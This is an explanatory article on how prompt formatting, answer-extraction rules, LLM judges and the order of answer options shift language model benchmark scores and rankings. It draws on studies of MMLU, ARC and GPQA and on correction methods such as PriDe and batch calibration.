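# How prompt wording, formatting and answer order change the benchmark scores of language models

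## How a benchmark score is produced

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers run a model on the questions and publish the percentage it gets right, which readers use to compare models. A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Whoever runs the benchmark therefore has to turn each question into a prompt, then use the model's probabilities or the text it generates to decide whether its answer is right. Both steps involve choices unrelated to the subject of the question, such as whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Answer". In experiments, such choices have changed scores by tens of points. The order of the answer options also affects scores.

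Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Its four-option questions cover 57 subjects, and many of the questions come from practice exams. The paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the copy that later researchers use has 14,042. Each question, together with its correct answer, is called an item.

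### From item to prompt

Take a school science question that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, use as an example. In the dataset it is a record with a question, a list of options and a note of which option is correct. A template arranges these fields and adds the words and punctuation around them. One template might give:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
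Choices:
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:
```

Another might give:

```
QUESTION - Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
CHOICES - [I] basalt  [II] iron  [III] magma  [IV] quartz
ANSWER -
```

The correct answer to both prompts is iron. The prompts have the same fields in the same order, introduced by the same words, and differ only in capitals, separators, spacing and the style of the option labels. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "equivalent formats" in roughly this sense. The prompt format is this layout, as distinct from the content, and a perturbation is any change to the prompt that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

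Although a person would hardly notice the difference, the model receives a different sequence of tokens and computes different probabilities from it. Even a single space can matter, because most tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before every option label so that the label and the expected answer are the same token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that some studies make the space before the answer letter a token of its own and others do not.

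The template may also put a few solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting. Leaving them out is zero-shot prompting. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed five solved examples for each subject and opened every prompt with a line naming the subject. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9% with solved examples and about 37.7% without. The examples show the model what an answer should look like as well as something about the subject, so they are part of the format problem too. Gu and colleagues chose theirs by hand, partly to avoid sets in which nearly all the correct answers have the same letter.

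### From output to right or wrong

In likelihood scoring, the evaluator takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions of this method.

In symbol scoring, the prompt shows all the options and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the labels "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. This is the original MMLU procedure. It takes little compute, but it assumes that the model's next token would be its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this assumption can fail. The model may be about to begin a sentence such as "I believe the answer is…", in which case the labels share only the probability left over from words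 such as "I". It may also give "A" a high probability because "A" is an English article.

Hybrid scoring keeps the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the option texts, here "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz". An option may run to several tokens, so the evaluator adds up the logarithms of their probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

log P(option | prompt) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

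Summing log-probabilities penalises longer options. Suppose a one-token option has probability 0.10, and each token of a three-token option has probability 0.30. The longer option's probability is 0.30³ = 0.027, so it loses, although each of its tokens is three times as likely. Evaluators therefore often divide the sum by the number of tokens or characters, or subtract the log-probability the option would have without the question, which corrects for phrases that are rare whatever the question. Gu and colleagues tried these corrections on 15 models and found that none was best on every benchmark. Dividing by characters was best for every model on HellaSwag, and the subtraction was best for every model on OpenBookQA.

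Cloze scoring, named after fill-in-the-blank tests, also compares the probabilities a model assigns to the option texts, but the prompt doesn't list the options. It ends at "Answer:" after the question, and the evaluator tries each option as the continuation. An option like "none of the above" makes no sense under this method because the model isn't shown the other options. Weak models often score better with cloze scoring because it doesn't require them to handle lettered options. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that the small model Falcon-7B scored 40.2% on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge with cloze scoring and 25.9%, about chance, with letters. The stronger Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with cloze scoring and 81.3% with letters.

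Many commercial models can't be graded by likelihood because their providers don't release the probabilities. The evaluator instead has the model write a reply, then applies answer extraction, a fixed rule that finds the final answer in the text. The prompt usually makes the answer easier to find by specifying its format. One OpenAI template, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, requires step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) and then a last line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter. The rule searches for that pattern.

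Evaluators differ in how they handle a reply when the pattern is missing. *ABCD* (2026) describes the rules for MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU with up to ten options. The evaluator first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter. If earlier rules fail, it takes the last free-standing capital between A and J, so a reply ending "I cannot tell" would then count as option I. If no rule finds an answer, the evaluator picks one at random. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses five patterns in sequence and then asks a small language model to name the chosen letter, keeping the pattern's result only as a fallback. This method catches more phrasings, but Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that extractors of this kind also make systematic errors.

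An LLM judge is a second language model that decides whether the tested model's answer is correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning. Such a judge can mark "mostly iron" as correct when the right option is B, whereas a rule that searches for the letter "B" would find nothing.

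But the judge has a prompt too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) worded the same judging instructions in two ways and had two models choose the better of two responses to each of ten questions. The majority verdict stayed the same on eight questions for one judge and seven for the other. Ten questions is a very small sample. I also expect a judge of factual answers to be steadier, because checking a response against a known answer depends less on taste than choosing between two responses.

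The last step is to average the results, which is done in two ways. Biderman and colleagues count every MMLU question equally, as the original code does, and warn that averaging the 57 subject scores instead can change the result by several points. Gu and colleagues prefer the subject average because it better represents the range of fields, and report that the choice seldom makes a big difference in practice.

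### One benchmark, three implementations

In 2023 the company Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. Meta had adapted the code of the benchmark's creators, while the leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, a library from the research group EleutherAI. Stanford's HELM suite had a third version of the MMLU evaluation.

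The prompts differed slightly. The original and HELM opened with a line naming the subject and the Harness did not; HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question; only the Harness put "Choices:" before the options. The grading differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM required the model to produce the right letter as its most probable next token out of the whole vocabulary, so that a model about to write "Zygote" got no credit even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three. The Harness compared whole answers, letter and text together. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three versions, with these results in percent:

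| Model | Original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B lost 15 points in the Harness and fell from first place, while the three weakest models gained 7 to 10 points. The prompt and the grading both changed, so the table cannot cleanly separate their effects. But the original and HELM versions also differ in both, and their scores are never more than 2.4 points apart, so the Harness's scoring of whole answers is the more likely cause of the shifts. EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote the Harness version to match the original. Published MMLU scores were still hard to compare a year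 later, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which introduced a leaderboard with standard prompts for that reason.

### Sampling error and format error

To judge whether a difference of a few points is large, it helps to know how much a score would vary by luck alone. Treat the items as a random draw from a big pool of similar questions. If the model would answer a share p of the pool correctly, then its score on n items has a standard error of

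√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is the typical distance between the score on this draw and the score on the whole pool. For a model that gets 70% right, it is about 0.4 points with MMLU's 14,042 items and 2.6 points with 300. Roughly 95% of draws land within two standard errors, so 70% on 300 items is compatible with anything from about 65% to 75%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. It also shows that when items come in related groups, the correct standard error can be over three times as large as the one the simple formula gives. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, add that the usual error bars are too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

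Published differences often fail this test. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public model comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses tokens) for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 items the standard error is about 3 points, and Epoch could not distinguish the differences from noise.

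More items shrink sampling error, but they do nothing about the format. Write the score under format f as

score = P + b + e

where P is the model's average over all reasonable formats, b is the amount by which format f raises or lowers it, and e is the sampling error. Every item goes through the same template, so averaging over more items reduces e and leaves b as it was. Suppose b is typically 2 points. The combined error is then √(2² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.3 points with 300 items and √(2² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.0 points with 14,042, and no number of items brings it below 2. Averaging over several formats does. Gu and colleagues reason along these lines when they test only 1,000 items from most of the larger datasets, on the grounds that formatting would generally swamp the extra precision.

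### Spread and rank measures

The simplest measure of the format's effect is the spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the highest minus the lowest score of one model on one task across a set of equivalent formats. A model that scores 61%, 64% and 70% under three formats has a spread of 9 percentage points. Adding formats can widen the spread but not narrow it, so spreads from 10 formats and from 100 are not directly comparable.

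If a format raised or lowered every model equally, comparisons would survive it. Two rank correlations measure how far they do. Spearman's correlation takes the difference d between each model's two ranks and computes, for K models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's τ is based on pairs of models instead. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The share of pairs in the same order is (τ + 1)/2, which is around 0.5 for unrelated rankings.

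For the original and Harness columns above, the squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ is 0.79. Of the 28 pairs of models, 23 keep their order, a share of 0.82. Both values look high even though a different model is best in each column. Published values also need care, because Alzahrani and colleagues say they report the rescaled measure but print plain τ under their tables. For one value printed as 0.455, their scores put 40 of 55 pairs in the same order, a share of 0.73.

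A score validly measures an ability to the extent that models score higher because they have more of it, not because the template or the grading suits them. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B on the easy ARC science questions. It scored 72.4% with cloze scoring but only 26.5% with lettered options, so the lower score was a poor measure of what the model knew about science.

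## Experiments that change the prompt format or the grading

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues measured how much scores change when only the prompt's formatting changes. For each task, they used a program to vary the formatting while keeping the instruction, the solved examples and their order fixed. Later studies often start from these results, including studies that attribute much of the effect to how answers are graded.

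### A grammar for prompt formats

The program follows a grammar, a set of rules for building formats from small parts. The basic part is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields with a line break, a comma or another connector, and make lists whose items have a numbering style (A, B, C or I, II, III) and a wrapper such as square brackets. Equivalent formats keep the same descriptors, so the program may write "PASSAGE" for "Passage", but not "Text". Further rules exclude some layouts that people are unlikely to type, though Sclar and colleagues concede that a few odd ones remain, such as those with double colons.

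The experiments used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice, and in the other 34 the model sorted texts into categories. The models were Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Except where noted, the results below use likelihood scoring.

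With 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

Ten formats can easily miss the extremes, but testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 evaluations per task. Sclar and colleagues used Thompson sampling to spend fewer. For each format, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. After s correct and f wrong answers the distribution is

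Beta(α + s, β + f)

where α and β encode a starting guess. In each round the algorithm draws one random value from every format's distribution, tries the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Bad formats soon stop producing high draws, so most of the evaluations go to the contenders. Half the budget goes on finding the best format and half on finding the worst. In a trial with 51,200 evaluations per task, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, against 4 points for dividing the evaluations equally among the formats.

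When this search was run on 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56, and 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, with a maximum of 88. OpenAI did not release all of GPT-3.5's probabilities, so its answers had to match the start of the expected text instead of being scored by likelihood. On the other models, matching gave wider spreads than likelihood scoring, so the difference in grading probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5's scores varied less.

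These figures compare the best format with the worst, so someone who picks a format without searching should expect a smaller shift. Across 500 formats, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 points on the median task.

Even so, shifts of this size can change which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, the loser won by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Choosing one "good" format for every model wouldn't help much, because different formats work well for different models. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. The format error b therefore differs between models and doesn't cancel when they all get the same prompt.

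### Two colons

In one task, task280, the model reads a short passage and decides whether it concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. One format introduces the two fields with "passage:" and "answer:". Another drops the colons and leaves a space after each word. Accuracy was 4% with the first format and 83% with the second.

Random guessing among four categories would get 25% right, so guessing can't explain a score of 4%. Unreadable replies can't explain it either, since likelihood scoring always selects one of the four categories. The model must have systematically chosen wrong categories. For example, it would score about 4% if it gave nearly every passage the same label and that label fitted only 4% of them. Whatever the cause, the score under the first format is very weak evidence about whether the model can distinguish the categories.

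Colons don't always lower scores. When Sclar and colleagues graded by matching the start of the written answer, the format with colons scored 61% and the one without scored 33%. They don't name the model in either comparison, so the model may have changed along with the grading. On the same task, GPT-3.5 scored between 80% and 85% across the formats searched, while LLaMA-2-70B ranged from 4% to 84%.

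A single formatting feature rarely predicts how accuracy will change. Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks with 500 formats each and compared the accuracies for different values of one feature. Changing the separator after the descriptor produced accuracies with almost no overlap on 22% of the tasks. Changing the numbering style did so on 10%, and changing the capitalization or item wrappers did so on none. The effect of one change also doesn't reliably predict the effect of the next. On 24 tasks, this time graded by matching the start of the written answer, the researchers altered formats in two successive steps. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. An evaluator therefore can't find the best format by improving one feature at a time.

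### The objection that the grading is at fault

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from graders that miss correct answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format, so they varied more than Sclar's formats did. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues compared likelihood scoring with an LLM judge that read the model's written reply.

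On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates under likelihood scoring, and 0.5 points with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Older models also benefited. Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2, and its average score rose from 37% to 56%. This suggests that poor grading had also exaggerated the prompt sensitivity of models from the generation that Sclar and colleagues tested.

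A judge isn't always necessary. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a rule that simplified expressions before comparing them gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. The problem therefore comes from rules that don't fit the answers.

Hua and colleagues also checked their judge model against a second judge, which gave similar results on ARC-Challenge, and against human graders, who agreed closely with it on most benchmarks. They did not test whether rewording the judge's instructions would change its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges. Even with the disagreement that appeared when a judge received the identical prompt twice subtracted, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the judge had to rate a summary from one to five. Unlike Hua's judge, these judges were not given a known correct answer, so the result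 is more a reason to check a judge's stability than evidence against Hua's findings.

Hua's results on GPQA are less reassuring. Human graders marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and only 52% of the questions got the same verdict every time. An average score can hide these changes, because the total stays the same if a new template makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Many of the changes may come from guesses on questions the model couldn't answer. Those would have little effect on the average, but they would still matter to anyone who wants to know which questions a model can answer.

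The stability of the rankings on GPQA also depends on which models are compared. With the judge, the average rank correlation was 0.90 for all seven models but 0.50 for the four open ones. Adding stronger commercial models makes a ranking look more stable because strong models tend to stay ahead of weak ones. The correlation of 0.50 is much higher than the 0.15 that likelihood scoring gave for the same four models, but it's too low to rank close competitors reliably.

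### Changing one thing at a time

Another weakness of the multiple-choice comparison is that Hua and colleagues switched from likelihood scoring to written answers and replaced the grader at the same time. Their experiment therefore can't show which change made the scores more stable.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) ran a cleaner test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* by grading the same outputs more than once. They asked five small models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, then took the first character of each reply as the answer. Most replies began with a word such as "The" or "Let", and average accuracy was 14%. A rule that searched for phrases like "the correct answer is" gave 76% on the same replies. Four other prompts, which did not ask for reasoning, averaged 80%, so the first-character rule caused nearly all of the apparent drop in accuracy.

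Grading written answers instead of answer probabilities can also make results less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added typos to MMLU questions and swapped words in them, and compared the most probable answer letter with the choice in the model's written reply. For Gemma-7B, the two disagreed on 57% of questions, and the written choice changed less when the question changed. For Mistral-7B, they disagreed on only 10%, and neither was clearly more stable. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found written answers less sensitive to the prompt format. Some of the improvement Hua and colleagues saw may therefore come from letting the models write their answers rather than from the judge.

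In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of all eight of their open models varied more across formats when written answers had to match the expected text exactly than with likelihood scoring. For Gemma-2-9B, the average standard deviation was 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with likelihood scoring. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, had found likelihood scoring very unstable for a Gemma-2 model of the same size.

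Differences in the prompts probably explain the conflicting results. Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples before each question, in the same format as the question, which shows the model that an answer comes next. Several of Hua's templates asked for a sentence such as "The answer is" followed by the choice, so the model's next token would be "The" rather than its answer. Likelihood scoring works well when the prompt leads straight to the answer. Grading written answers works well if the grader can recognize an answer in whatever form the model writes it.

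### When the grader cannot read the answer

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured readability separately from accuracy. He put each question into five wrappers, templates that ask for the answer in different forms, including a bare answer, a labelled field and JSON, a text format that programs can read. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times per wrapper, for 140,000 outputs in total. The Format Sensitivity Index is the spread across the wrappers under another name. A companion index gives the corresponding range for the share of outputs from which the grader could read an answer. In points, averaged over the benchmarks:

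| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 shows how such a collapse happens. The JSON wrapper included an instruction not to use markdown, a notation for formatting text, but 85.3% of the model's outputs began with a code fence, the markdown symbol that marks a block of code. The grader could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. With another wrapper, the same model scored above 75%. Mehta adjusted for average differences between models, benchmarks and wrappers and found that, across all combinations of the three, a 10-point fall in readable outputs was associated with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy.

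These ranges probably overstate what a typical benchmark would show. Mehta limited every output to 24 tokens, which left little room for the reasoning that one wrapper asked for before the answer. All four models date from 2024. The sample is also too small to attribute Qwen's steadiness to its size. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching rule failed on 21% of GPQA answers from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, but on only 3.6% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3.

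An unwanted code fence should count as an error if the test is meant to help a developer whose program would crash on it, but not if the test is meant to show how much science Phi-4 has learned. *PromptPort* (2026) measures the effect of such formatting errors by scoring outputs before and after a program strips fences and other extra text. On a task of extracting camera details from text, Qwen-7B's score rose from 0.421 to 0.588 and Gemma-9B's from 0.685 to 0.745, which narrowed the gap between the two models by 40%.

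### Format effects in readable answers

Formatting can change scores even when the grader can read nearly all the answers, which suggests that grading is not the whole explanation. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested this with models that answer questions about images, varying the punctuation and labels of the options in 48 combinations. In the 16 combinations that shared one separator between options, Gemma-3's accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 78.1%. This 1.5-point range is far smaller than the 76-point spread, but differences of this size matter when models are close. Across the 48 combinations, the best model's lead over the second varied from 0.1 to 3.8 points.

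Formats that change how the model writes its solution can do more damage. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard competition problems in mathematics. One prompt asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Another required JSON with separate fields for the known values, the approach, the checked steps and the answer. A third asked for the same content in prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of a longer and more demanding prompt. Accuracy in percent was:

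| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Fan reports no failures to read an answer, but the grading could still explain part of the loss. If the grader couldn't find the answer field, it took the last number in the reply, so a reply cut off by the length limit could still yield an answer, usually a wrong one. Such cut-offs account for much of Haiku's loss. GPT-4o-mini gives better evidence that the format itself lowers scores, because its loss persisted when Fan allowed four times as many tokens and no reply was cut off. Letting the models reason freely first and convert the result to JSON afterwards recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the models did worse because they had to solve the problem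 and produce the JSON at the same time.

On AIME, a mathematics competition, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with the JSON prompt, a net loss of seven problems out of 133. These results don't show that a colon or a bracket affects reasoning, because Fan's JSON instructions are also much longer than the step-by-step prompt (1,774 characters against 82) and ask for a different kind of reply. GPT-4o-mini scored 51% when it only had to produce valid JSON, without the prescribed fields, and 60% with ordinary reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

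### Newer models and remedies

Seleznyov and colleagues repeated much of Sclar's design with newer models, using 52 tasks and 10 formats. On a subset of 10 tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The two large models' spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Reasoning may also help, since *Brittlebench* (2026) found that perturbed prompts hurt Claude Opus 4.5 less when it used chain-of-thought.

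Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relation between model size and the spread in scores among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* covers 50 open models and reports that larger models are less sensitive, as are models with fine-tuning or solved examples in the prompt. However, it measures how the parts of a prompt combine to influence the output, not how much benchmark scores change.

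Seleznyov and colleagues also compared ways of reducing the effect. The best for their small models was batch calibration, which corrects for a model's general preference for certain answers. For each possible answer y to item x, it computes

log p(y | x) − average of log p(y | x′) over the items x′ in a batch

and chooses the answer with the highest result. If a format makes the model favour "yes" on every item, the subtraction removes that preference. The method raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. It assumes, however, that the answers are fairly evenly distributed. When the researchers made one answer correct for 90% of the items, batch calibration suffered more than any other method, because it treated a justified preference for the common answer as a bias.

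Fine-tuning on examples in many formats raised accuracy, but it significantly reduced the spread on only one of eight models and increased it on another. Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, since one bad format could pull down the average. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers instead took a majority vote over the answers from several formats, which requires no access to probabilities. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with accuracy almost unchanged. The drawback is that the model has to answer every question once per format.

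## Experiments that move or relabel the answer choices

The place of the correct answer among the options shouldn't affect a score either. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested this by moving the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU item. Meta's llama-30B scored 53.1% on the original benchmark, 68.2% with all the correct answers at A, and 41.2% with all of them at D. Other models had different strong and weak positions (zero-shot accuracy in percent):

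| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

With every answer at A, llama-30B beat GPT-3.5, which was 14 points ahead on the original benchmark.

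Moving the answer choices changes scores because of selection bias, a model's tendency to choose certain options regardless of their content. On 1,000 items with 250 correct answers at each letter, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Putting all the correct answers at A therefore raises the model's score. The favoured letter differs even between models of one family with the same training data, so the frequency of each letter in that data can't fully explain the bias.

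### Token bias and position bias

A model that picks A too often may favour the letter A (token bias) or the first option in the list (position bias). Results from an ordinary prompt can't show which, because A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two biases with two experiments. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of recall across the answer letters. The recall for A, for example, is the share of items with the correct answer at A that the model gets right. RStd is zero for a model that does equally well wherever the answer is.

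The first experiment shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every position, so a preference for the first option no longer favours any one letter. Any remaining imbalance between the letters should be token bias. GPT-3.5's RStd on MMLU hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. The second experiment removed the labels and had the model choose among the option texts, which leaves only position bias. GPT-3.5's RStd fell to 1.0. For this model, the letters seem to matter much more than the positions.

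The evidence is less clear for other models. Removing the labels lowered RStd by 6.4 points on average across 20 models, but llama-30B's fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 and Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Without the labels, Zheng and colleagues also had to grade the open models by the length-adjusted probabilities of the option texts instead of the probabilities of the letters, and this change could account for some of the fall.

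Alzahrani and colleagues ran a version of the shuffling test on 11 models and found it inconclusive. If position played no part, RStd should stay about the same. It did for GPT-3.5, but it rose by 15 points for Llama-2-7B and fell by 9 for Llama-2-70B-chat. Position bias could explain both changes, since it may add to a model's token bias or partly cancel it. But accuracy also fell for all 11 models, so the out-of-order labels may just have made the questions harder. The researchers then replaced the letters with rare symbols such as "œ" and "§", which have no natural order, and shuffled again. The bias still changed unpredictably. Token bias and position bias probably both exist, in proportions that depend on the model.

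### Dividing out the preference for a label

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe, that doesn't need to tell the two biases apart. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a label is proportional to a product:

preference for the label × belief in the option's content

Suppose an item has two options. With the right answer at A, the model gives A a probability of 80%. After the options swap places, it gives A 50%. In odds of A against B:

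right answer at A: label odds × content odds = 0.8/0.2 = 4

right answer at B: label odds ÷ content odds = 0.5/0.5 = 1

Multiplying the two lines gives label odds squared = 4, so the model's label odds are 2 to 1 in favour of A. Dividing the first by the second gives content odds squared = 4, so its content odds are also 2 to 1 in favour of the right answer. The corrected probability of the right answer is therefore two thirds, whichever order the evaluator uses.

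PriDe presents a four-option item in four rotations, so that each option text appears once at each letter, and averages each letter's log-probability across the rotations. Each text contributes equally to all four averages, so the differences between them reflect the model's preference for the labels. Doing this for every item would quadruple the computation, so PriDe estimates the average preference from a small sample, typically 5% of the items, and divides the model's answer probabilities on the remaining items by that preference.

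On ARC-Challenge, PriDe lowered RStd by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, with about 15% more computation. Averaging the probabilities over all four rotations of every item lowered RStd by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but took four times the computation. PriDe relies on the preference being similar across items, and it can increase RStd, as it did for Llama-2-70B on MMLU, from 4.1 to 5.7.

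A lower bias score also doesn't guarantee steadier answers, as Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, showed with 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They put each item to the model in every rotation. If the model sticks to the same option text, its answers land once on each letter. Only items on which it changes its choice can make the letter counts uneven, which leads to an exact identity:

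unevenness of the letter counts = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of items on which the chosen option changes with the order. The skew measures how unevenly the answers to those items are spread across the letters, as the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Corrections like PriDe mainly reduced the skew and left almost as many flips as before. Multiplying each option's probabilities from an order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips and reduced reversals in the model rankings, although the models settled on a wrong option for some of the items that stopped flipping.

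Accuracy under any two rotations can differ by at most the flip rate, because an item that doesn't flip is either right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation. More accurate models flip less (the rank correlation is −0.95), and flips are most common on items where the model gives its top two options similar probabilities.

### Rankings of eleven models

Alzahrani and colleagues examined how such changes affect a leaderboard. When every correct answer in MMLU was at B, Llama-2-7B-chat rose from tenth place to second among the 11 models. The paper gives eight places as the largest shift, but its results contain a larger one. When every correct answer was at A, the plain Llama-2-7B went from last place, with 41.8%, to first, with 66.4%, although it led Yi-34B by only 0.2 points and "joint first" would be fairer. Kendall's τ between the original ranking and the new one was 0.455 with the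 correct answers at A, 0.527 at B and at C, and 0.855 at D. These runs used all 14,042 items, so sampling error can't explain changes of this size.

Randomly reordering the options is a more realistic test than putting every correct answer at A. With random reordering, τ was 0.564, so 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, and Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. Options such as "Both A and B" stop making sense when they move, so the researchers used only 300 items, 100 in each of three subjects, all of which they had checked and edited by hand.

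With 300 items and typical scores near 37%, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. In the original order, the models from third to eighth place were within 6.3 points of each other, so several could have swapped places by chance. The largest change was Yi-6B's loss of 8.3 points, which would be slightly more than two standard errors of the difference if the errors in its two scores were independent. A change of that size isn't very surprising for the most extreme of 11 models. The shuffling test is therefore much weaker evidence of unstable rankings than its τ suggests.

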